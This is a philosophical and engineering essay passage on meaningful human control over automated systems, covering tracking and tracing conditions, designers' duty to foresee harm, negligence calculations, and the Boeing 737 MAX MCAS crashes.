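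Now suppose there was no cyclist and the software misread a shadow. The reason behind the design is as good as before, but the car has responded to something irrelevant. Tracking fails if shadows regularly make the car swerve, but one mistake does not prove that it has failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only reasonable reliability and let the threshold depend on the purpose.

The car might instead have been following a regulator's reasons. The driver wanted to cross a solid line to overtake, and the controller steered back because the law forbids it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should obey the public rules of traffic, not necessarily a driver's private interpretation of them. The tracking condition can therefore hold even though the car prevented the driver from overtaking.

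The designer's reasons are harder to judge. A manufacturer might make the car swerve around potholes to reduce warranty claims for broken suspension. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. Their example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Both conditions hold, and the commander is plainly culpable. By that standard, the manufacturer's wish to save money might count too. But they also say that only *relevant* moral reasons count, and that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral judgment. Someone who thinks warranty costs are irrelevant to where a car should steer will conclude that tracking has failed.

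It also matters who understands the system. If the chief engineer in the shadow example knew about the fault and knew that people would hold her accountable for it, tracing holds through her, even if the driver had no idea that the car could overrule the steering. If the driver had learned about the fault in training and still switched the system on in a street full of shadows, tracing holds through the driver too.

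But suppose the engineers knew about the fault and assumed drivers would deal with it and take the blame, while the driver accepted that responsibility but believed the software never made such mistakes. Each side has only half of the required understanding, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and regard it as a responsibility gap.

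A machine can be under meaningful human control while its operator is not in control of it. When the chief engineer is the only person who meets the tracing condition, the driver is closer to a passenger. The driver may still have had a duty to check the car beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow the pilot to do what may be needed. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for being unable to act later. But pilots have to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them was at fault, the responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

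### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to design a system from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) breaks them down into four properties that a design team can work on.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" that the machine stays within. Car makers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which their automation can work. The moral version adds where and how it ought to work. For the swerving car, the domain might allow an emergency swerve only into an empty lane. Engineers can enforce physical limits, for example with flight-envelope protection, which stops a pilot's command from taking an aircraft beyond its safe range. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to stay unclear. They want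 people, not software, to decide when to cross them.

People and software also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A car is in danger if the driver believes the software is steering while the software has assigned the steering to the driver. Designers must also decide how detailed the representations have to be. The software might need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it might also need an estimate of their age and intentions.

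The third property relates responsibility to ability and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and others, which amounts to

responsibility ≤ control authority ≤ ability

Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use. So if the wheelchair's user could not push hard enough to overrule the software, the user is not responsible for the left turn. The rule also applies to a driver who is allowed to take over at any time but has lost track of the traffic, or has lost skill from lack of practice. This driver formally has final authority but has little ability to use it, and a last-second alert does not restore that ability.

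Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. With a forward link, anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. With a backward link, investigators can readily identify the human decisions that led to any outcome. This requires records of how much authority the controller had at the time of the swerve and who chose the rule for setting it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they argue that tracing fails without the records, even if everyone involved acted responsibly.

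They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. But the properties come in degrees, and nobody has said how much of each is enough, so they are more useful for finding faults in a design than for certifying it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) has begun to test in a driving simulator when drivers feel they have such control.

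### Objections

In ordinary speech, you control a car if you can make it go where you want. It is odd to call a car "under human control" just because it follows a rule that a regulator wrote years ago, while the person in the driver's seat turns the wheel with no effect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that morally relevant control does not require being close to the effect in space or time. Khomkhunsorn adds a distinction from the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which may be partial or indirect, and argues that either is enough for responsibility. The drunk driver case supports this, since the driver is responsible despite having lost direct control by the time of the crash. The reply works for engineers, managers and regulators whose earlier choices shaped what the car did, but it does not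 show that an uninformed driver had control in either sense. Using "control" this broadly is harmless only if writers always say who has it, and a phrase like "under meaningful human control" makes that easy to leave out.

Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition, and describe it as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory. Some people avoid the word "control", and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing crises, notes that "appropriate human judgment" is a rival term.

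Another objection is that the account does not say whose reasons take priority when they conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say the answer depends on context and moral norms. A definition can reasonably leave the question open, but an engineer has to program a way to resolve the conflict. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes software that scores how well a car's planned path fits the reasons of its driver, a nearby cyclist and a policymaker. If a score falls too low, the software prompts the car to plan a new path, which may briefly break a traffic rule to spare the cyclist discomfort or relieve the driver's impatience. The software detects the conflict, but people still have to decide how much weight to give a cyclist's discomfort relative to traffic law.

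Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. A driver who believes the right-hand lane is clear has a motivating reason to move into it, but if a cyclist is there, the driver has a normative reason not to. Veluwenkamp argues that machines should track normative reasons, because people under hypnosis also act on motives and are not generally considered to be in control.

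But many normative reasons belong to no one in particular. The fact that a swerve would save a cyclist is a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are like this. If they are right, we can't work out which of the three is responsible from the fact that the car responded to such a reason. Veluwenkamp sees three options. One can reject moral theories of this kind, though that is a lot for a design standard to require. One can go back to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or one can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, and the example of the swerving car supports it, because changing who understood the car affected who had to answer for the swerve. Whether the swerve was acceptable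 depended on whose reasons the car followed.

Much therefore depends on the tracing condition, which a company might try to satisfy on paper by naming a "responsible engineer" or making every driver tick a box accepting responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply persuasively that a name is not enough, because the person has to understand the system. They say that even a strict legal duty would not put a weapon under a commander's control if the commander lacked training or did not regard the weapon's actions as their own. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could shut it down immediately and whether the enemy could take it over. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this.

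The tracing condition still has two weak points. First, it covers people who are merely "in the position to understand", and a company might claim that this includes any driver who was given a long manual. Second, an engineer could meet both parts of the condition by understanding a fault and expecting to be blamed for it, yet have no power to delay the sale of the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing guarantees that some people are able and motivated to prevent harm, but the two parts do not guarantee that they are able. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority fixes this second problem, so the four properties improve on the original account as well as translating it for engineers.

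### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that armed forces replace "control" with "command". They understand meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. In war, such oversight depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and it slows decisions that automation was meant to speed up. It also fits badly with armies' practice of assigning responsibility through the chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which keeps the word "control".

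Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result, and a subordinate decides how to achieve it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, had already used the phrase for a different scheme. In that scheme, people set out in advance what an autonomous system may do in various situations, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

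Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional story. A soldier needs urgent surgery, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander sends the casualty away in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander chooses a partly concealed route from three offered by the vehicle's software. The vehicle's orders are to put concealment before speed and, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, to notify the commander and make a recommendation. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour while it is under way, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

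Suppose the soldier had died on the detour. Hepworth and colleagues hold that humans remain accountable because they made the chain of decisions that led to the vehicle's use. The commander could answer for sending the vehicle and for the limits in the order. But approval given after the vehicle has started the detour does not show that the commander controlled the decision to take it. The commander's blame would depend largely on whether they understood, or should have understood, what the vehicle would do when the link failed, which is the tracing condition again. Since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required constant supervision, the proposal is a better argument against joystick-style oversight than against their account.

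Command also works differently when the subordinate is a machine. Unlike a human driver, the vehicle could not be blamed for recklessness if it exceeded the limit. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust mission command relies on does not extend to machines. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's side of "shared understanding", and that someone would have to translate a commander's intent into a form software can use.

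The idea does not apply well to civilian life. The commander in the story sets the vehicle's limits and can choose not to send it, but most drivers get whatever limits the manufacturer chose, and a wheelchair user may have no other way of getting around.

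## The designer's duty to anticipate

Most operators work within limits that an engineer set long before they used the machine. The engineer did not choose any particular swerve the machine makes and may never have imagined it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), is an early account of why so much still depends on the engineer.

Wiener disagreed with the common assumption that a machine built by humans must always remain open to human correction. After 10 to 20 hours of play, programs that learned checkers could beat the people who had written them, so a machine could exceed its designer's skill. Machines also act faster than people can understand their actions, so a correction may come too late, just as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it.

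An off switch does not solve the problem, because an operator without timely information does not know when to press it. Wiener compares this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they receive no information about their body's position. In another of his examples, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output, learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier, and goes bankrupt.

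Wiener concludes that if we cannot interfere once a machine has started, we must make certain that we gave it the goal we actually want. How much the designer must anticipate therefore depends on whether the operator can intervene. When a driver can feel the steering assistance and push back, the designer can reasonably leave some errors for the driver to correct. But if the controller swerves in a fifth of a second, too fast for the driver to correct, the designer has to get the swerve right beforehand.

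Software can fail to carry out its designers' good intentions. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what designers intend and what they write in a specification. A designer may want a car to avoid people, while the specification tells it to brake for anything its sensors classify as a pedestrian. The car could then fail to brake for a person in an unusual costume because its sensors don't classify them as a pedestrian.

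### How designers' responsibility gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, later applied them to machine learning. Nissenbaum followed the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it. She worried that people would increasingly fail to step forward and answer for such harms.

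The first barrier is the problem of many hands, which obscures who caused the harm. The second is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards, which obscures the fault. Yet the errors that programmers can avoid change over time, and leaving a bug in is careless once a common tool would have found it. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer version of the excuse, in which the developers of a skin cancer detection system that is 94 per cent accurate can dismiss a missed tumour as one of the expected errors. But people decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and they can be asked to justify that decision.

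The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it intended nothing. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. However a court treats those terms, a customer who accepts them cannot give up the rights of a pedestrian who never saw them.

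These barriers are good reasons to be suspicious when a company says nobody could have known, but they do not prove that anyone knew.

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues against Matthias and Sparrow. A responsibility gap would arise only if people built, released and accepted machines that nobody can understand or control, and then also accepted that nobody answers for those machines. Neither decision is an inevitable result of the technology, and people could make the first without making the second. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. Johnson cites a 2012 report from the US Department of Defense that put less emphasis on independent robots and more on robots that support human decisions.

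Johnson also points out that the public expects engineers to answer for their work partly because engineers encouraged that expectation, for example by publishing codes of professional conduct. Engineers who ask for trust on the basis of such a code can hardly use complexity as an excuse when something goes wrong.

This argument gives us a strong reason not to treat complexity as an automatic excuse, but a weaker reason to blame a particular engineer. A society can decide who must explain a harm and who must pay for it, but that decision doesn't make a careful engineer careless. To judge whether an engineer was careless, we have to ask what they could have foreseen.

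### Foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseeable harm

Porter describes a care home with robots that help residents stand up. The robots adapt their pressure and speed to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

If the designers had seen this happen in tests and sold the robot anyway, they would have foreseen the harm and would be to blame for it unless they had a very good justification.

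Or suppose the designers had never seen it because they had only tested the robot in a quiet laboratory. Care homes are noisy, and a careful designer would have tested for that. This is negligence, which Porter defines as falling below a reasonable standard of care. The designers didn't know about the danger, but they are to blame for failing to find out. Porter gives a similar example in which developers rushing to meet a deadline overlook the effect of dappled sunlight on a self-driving car's sensors.

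Suppose the designers had tested the robot with noise, with unusual instructions and with every combination a careful team would have thought of. Then they could not reasonably have foreseen Tom's injury, and by the usual standard there would be no ground for blaming them. But they would still have to investigate, warn other care homes and repair the robots. If they did nothing and another resident suffered the same injury a month later, they could no longer say it was unforeseeable.

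The duty to monitor begins before anyone gets hurt. A designer who knows that testing cannot cover everything needs a way to hear about people like Tom. If the company never set one up, it is to blame for not knowing about later injuries.

Designers can also foresee that a machine will injure people without knowing whom. Porter counts a harm as foreseen if it falls within a known error rate. By that standard, a company that sells 10,000 household robots and expects ten injuries foresees all ten. This weakens Matthias's claim that a manufacturer is not responsible for a particular error it could not predict. The company may still be blameless, since some risks are worth taking. But it has to justify taking the risk and cannot claim that it didn't know about it.

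What designers can be expected to foresee depends on how much experience people have with a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, onto the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected. Nobody would accept that as an excuse today, but worms were new then, and perhaps he could not have predicted the speed. Still, he knew he was releasing something unfamiliar that could copy itself, which was a reason to test it on an isolated network first.

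Learning systems make prediction harder for a more technical reason. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examine a mathematical framework called "probably approximately correct" learning. Roughly, it can guarantee that

with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases

where the designer can choose δ and ε to be as small as they like, given enough training examples. Marino and Tamburrini note that some simple-looking problems provably have no such guarantee. Where one exists, it limits how often the system makes errors but not how bad they are. If ε is 0.001, a controller that makes a million decisions can be expected to make up to 1,000 errors, and those might all occur when somebody is in the way.

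Engineers usually train a system on some examples and test it on others. A good test result can mislead them if neither set resembles the conditions in which the machine will operate. So a designer often knows that a learned controller will sometimes fail, but not when. That is a reason to test the most dangerous situations separately instead of relying on an average score.

Marino and Tamburrini deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Parents and pet owners sometimes have to answer for damage they did not directly control, and producers who profit from an activity have to bear its costs. But they describe this as a shift from moral responsibility to liability. Their argument is a good reason to make a company compensate Tom, but no reason to think that his injury was anyone's fault.

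### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A designer, like a drunk driver, makes the morally important choice well before the harm occurs. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have been able to foresee at that point to be responsible for the harm.

Manuel Vargas raised the problem in 2005 with the example of Jeff, a manager who lays off workers callously. Jeff is callous because, as a teenager, he set out to become more like some obnoxious boys he admired. He could not have foreseen the layoffs then, so it is hard to trace his blame for them back to that choice. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff did not need to foresee them in such detail, because he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly.

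Whether a designer could have foreseen a harm also depends on how specifically we describe it. Hardly any designer could foresee that a car would fail to detect this child in these shadows, so requiring that much detail would almost always excuse designers, but nearly all could foresee that it would hurt someone somewhere, so requiring only that would almost never excuse them. A sensible standard between these is that the designer must have been able to foresee the danger in enough detail to do something about it. Foreseeing that the camera may fail in patchy light is enough, because the designer then knows what to test.

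Porter instead treats the use of an autonomous machine as delegation. The delegators are the developers who set the machine's limits, the regulators who approve it and the user who hands over the task. In Porter's view, any harm the machine causes is attributable to them as if they had acted personally, whether or not they foresaw it, so they have to justify their decision to delegate.

Whether designers are also to blame is a separate question. They avoid blame only if they were not negligent, they considered moral values such as fairness as well as the probability and severity of harm, and the machine's purpose justifies the risk.

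The last requirement is very strict. In another of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Because of striped shadows, the car detects the child late and prompts Jacinta to take over without giving her enough time. The car hits and injures the child. Porter suggests that convenience may not justify the risk, which would leave Jacinta open to blame even if she was not negligent. But if the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, she would be open to blame for choosing the safer way to travel.

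Porter replies that the risks are of a new kind, that the machines can behave in surprising ways, and that small risks add up when many people use the machines. These points apply less to Jacinta than to the developers and regulators, who make decisions for thousands of cars and have months to think them through.

### How much precaution is enough?

One common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that, over a controller's lifetime, a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 5,000,000 unless the operator intervenes. A safeguard that removes the danger costs 100 per unit. If c is the fraction of faults that operators catch in time, then

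expected loss per unit = (1 − c) × 5,000,000 / 10,000 = (1 − c) × 500

If operators catch no faults, the expected loss is 500, and the designer should clearly spend the 100 on the safeguard. If the designer assumes that operators catch 99 per cent of faults, the expected loss falls to 5, and the safeguard looks like a waste of money. But if operators actually catch only half, the expected loss is 250, and leaving out the safeguard is negligent on this test. The safeguard is worth its cost when operators catch less than 80 per cent of faults (c < 0.8).

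The fault, the safeguard and the possible loss are the same in each case. Only the assumption about the operator differs, so the designer has a duty to test that assumption. Boeing relied on such assumptions about 737 MAX pilots.

The same arithmetic shows how much a test is worth. Say the designer is 90 per cent confident that operators catch 99 per cent of faults, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they catch only half. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is

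0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 250 = 29.5

This is less than 100, so a designer who cannot test should leave the safeguard out. A conclusive test would let the designer add it only if operators turned out to catch half the faults, which brings the expected cost down to

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

The test therefore saves 15 per unit, or 150,000 if the company sells 10,000 units. If running it in a simulator would cost 20,000, a designer who skips it is negligent by their own figures, despite their confidence.

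The trial has to measure how often operators catch this fault when it occurs, perhaps after months in which nothing has gone wrong. Volunteers who know that a fault is coming will probably catch it more often. Jacinta could not have caught the car's error in the time she had, however attentive she was. When the machine is too fast for the person, as Wiener feared, c is close to 0 and the expected loss is close to the full 500.

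### What the calculation leaves out

The company saves 100 by omitting the safeguard, but somebody else may suffer the loss. The result of the calculation is the same whether the victim is the owner, who chose the machine and benefits from it, or a stranger who neither chose it nor benefits from it. Porter, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, argues that it matters morally who exposes whom to a risk, whether those exposed share in the benefits and whether they have any power to refuse.

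Averages can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. An average risk of 1 in 10,000 might mean that everyone faces the same small danger, or that nine people in ten face none and the tenth faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the sensors on Jacinta's car were slow to detect the child because they failed to distinguish the child's dark skin from the shadows, as Porter imagines, the child would have suffered an injustice as well as an injury.

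A workable rule would cap the risk to any one person and require a stronger justification when the people at risk gain nothing from the machine. Under this rule, a designer might have to fit the safeguard even when it costs somewhat more than the expected loss. Requiring every bystander's consent would be too strict, because nobody could drive even an ordinary car if each pedestrian had a veto.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of the operators. If the company omits the safeguard because operators will catch the faults, it saves 100, but the operators have to stay vigilant for years and may get the blame for a fault they miss. A fair comparison would include that effort, and a fair company would at least tell operators that it is relying on them.

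### Replies on the designer's behalf

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to a design. Suppose one engineer estimated how often a fault occurs, another assumed that operators would catch it, and a manager removed the safeguard. Each could reasonably have trusted the others' figures. Johnson argues that each is accountable for their own contribution. Porter narrows the group to those who make the final decisions to set the machine's limits, approve it and put it to use, which excludes a scientist whose discovery was used in the controller. Porter also suggests requiring these decision-makers to identify themselves and document their reasons. Porter's proposal would help, but somebody also has to check whether the separate figures are consistent. If the company assigns nobody to do this, whoever organised the work is responsible for the failure.

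Porter assumes that designers act voluntarily but admits that this may be optimistic, because people in powerful companies may have little say. If an employer insists on a bad decision, an engineer who might lose their job has a partial excuse for going along with it. They have less excuse for staying silent if they could have warned of the danger in writing. The pressure does not excuse the manager who applied it.

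Operators are sometimes to blame for misusing a machine. If a driver deliberately disables a sensor, most of the blame is the driver's. But Cooper and colleagues warn that companies can use the "human user as scapegoat" to distract from unclear or misleading designs, and they cite Tesla's treatment of accidents involving its Autopilot system. People often use technology in ways its designers did not intend, and many of these uses are easy to predict. If half of all trained operators miss a fault, the company should not call that misuse.

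**Withholding the controller would also do harm.** Porter accepts that some autonomous systems could save lives and rejects the view that using them is always wrong. Suppose the controller in the example prevents losses worth 200 a year for ten years, while operators catch half the faults. Without the safeguard, it prevents 2,000 in losses and causes 250 in expected harm, for a net benefit of 1,750. Adding the safeguard raises the net benefit to 1,900, so the controller's benefits are a reason to sell it but not to leave the safeguard out.

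The reply is stronger if the safeguard takes time to develop. Waiting a year would leave nine years of benefit, worth 1,800, minus 100 for the safeguard. The total of 1,700 is slightly worse than selling the controller at once without it. But the company could sell the controller now and add the safeguard after a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the expected harm in the first year is 25, and the net benefit is 2,000 − 25 − 100 = 1,875. An early release can therefore be defensible, provided the company tells people about the fault, limits the risk to bystanders in the meantime and adds the safeguard.

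## What accident investigations found

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner entered service in 2017 on the assumption that pilots would quickly correct any malfunction in a new piece of its flight software. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account of how the software came about is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after receiving some 600,000 pages of records. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concentrates on what Boeing expected of pilots.

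### How the 737 MAX software worked

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing one. But the 737 sits low to the ground because of its 1967 design, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. With the new engines, adding power at a steep angle tended to pitch the nose up further. In a test manoeuvre that regulators require, the control column's resistance also slackened as pilots pulled back, although the rules require a smooth feel. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these were not enough, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics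 Augmentation System, or MCAS.

MCAS could activate when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor's angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilot did not command this movement, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. The pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. This could repeat for the rest of the flight.

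Pulling back on the column was less effective, because the column moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser's rear edge, while MCAS moved the entire stabiliser. Whenever the pilots did not fully reverse an MCAS input, they had less control authority left to counter the next one. An international panel of regulators, quoted by the House Committee, thought a closer review would probably have identified that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

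The surest remedy was to use the two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The pilots then have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. These steps are part of the standard "runaway stabiliser" procedure, which pilots are supposed to know from memory.

### Three flights with the same fault

In October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The captain's control column started to shake, which is a stall warning, and didn't stop until the plane landed. The speed and altitude displays on the captain's side disagreed with those on the first officer's, and then MCAS began pushing the nose down.

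After this had happened several times, the captain switched off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, had recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do. In Jakarta the captain reported the disagreeing displays but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the cutout switches.

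The next day's crew took off as flight 610 without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots repeatedly countered these inputs but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees more than the right one. The captain's control column shook, the pilots' displays disagreed, and a general caution alert came on. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed it. He fully reversed the second push, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

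Switching off the stabiliser motor was the right procedure, but the crew still had to pull on the column to stay level. Air forces on the stabiliser also made the hand wheel hard to turn, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) explains. About half a minute before the impact, the crew apparently switched the motor back on and tried twice, briefly, to raise the nose. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

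### The four-second assumption

Aircraft makers sort possible failures by severity, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the runaway procedure. Boeing concluded that pilots could respond within about four seconds, the time assumed in federal guidance.

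Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would react quickly to an unwanted MCAS activation. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one and judged the outcome catastrophic. In the version Boeing eventually delivered, MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have had about 1.1 degrees to undo, while one who took ten seconds would have had the full 2.5.

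We cannot infer from one slow reaction how quickly pilots react in general. Another Boeing pilot flew one of the sessions and reacted faster. When a colleague asked whether training and knowledge of the system would make pilots quick enough, the faster pilot sensibly replied that the question needed more analysis. A designer who assumes they would be quick enough has a duty to test that assumption.

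Boeing ran simulator tests to classify the hazard, but the tests left out much of what made the real failure confusing. The engineers made the stabiliser move by itself without simulating the false sensor reading that would have caused it, so the pilots in the simulator had no shaking column or displays showing different readings. In the real flights, the crews faced several alerts that pointed to different checklists, with no guidance on which to do first.

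The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. None of the crews on the three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shared the fault because its guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a correct response and gave no clear direction about multiple alerts. The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it called for manufacturers to assess every alert that might accompany a failure, for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

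In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not redo its safety assessments after these changes. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification. Both accounts could be true if Boeing repeated the simulator check but not the full analysis.

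### What pilots and regulators did not know

Hours after senior managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. In 2013, an employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an older system called speed trim.

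An early design included a cockpit light for MCAS, but Boeing dropped the light. It would have come on if MCAS *failed* to activate, so it would not have warned either crew that the software was wrongly pushing the nose down. But every pilot would have learned from its label that MCAS existed. Boeing said it dropped the light because the speed trim warning light already covered the function. In notes from a 2014 meeting, an MCAS failure was rated minor with a warning and major without one, and the speed trim system was described as "not all that reliable".

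A different alert, which tells pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, would have been more useful. Regulators had certified it as a standard feature, but it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

Some people inside Boeing also lacked important facts. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Other employees had raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition rules out this kind of split between knowledge and the authority to act on it, although in this case a colleague could have told the engineer.

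Boeing denies hiding anything. In a 2020 letter to the House Committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a new system. The international panel's finding is consistent with both sides' accounts. The FAA knew something about MCAS, but separate groups received the information in fragments, so it was hard for anyone to see what the system could do.

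Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, and no rule required Boeing to report the ten-second result. That is a fair legal point, but it is a poor moral defense because Boeing was relying on the reactions of pilots it had not told about the danger. Readers can discount the strong language of the committee's Democratic staff, but the emails and test records are harder to discount because they are Boeing's own.

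The case against Boeing and the FAA is even stronger for the period between the crashes, because both then knew that a false sensor reading could set off MCAS. In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Neither the directive nor Boeing's first bulletin mentioned MCAS, though a later Boeing message to airlines did. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing and the FAA agreed that the software needed changing but let the aircraft fly in the meantime. An FAA office was reviewing the certification, and its draft implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. Managers were still reading the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

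### The dispute over the Ethiopian crash

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and attributed the crash to MCAS acting on a false sensor reading. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American, accepted the findings on MCAS but objected that the report had not properly examined the crew's performance. It thought the statement of probable cause should also have said that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. French investigators made a similar criticism. The Ethiopians and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB thought that something had struck the sensor, most likely a bird.

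The criticism of the crew is partly justified. The engines stayed at take-off power, so the aircraft kept accelerating, which made the hand wheel harder to turn. The crew also turned the motor back on, contrary to a directive the FAA had issued four months earlier.

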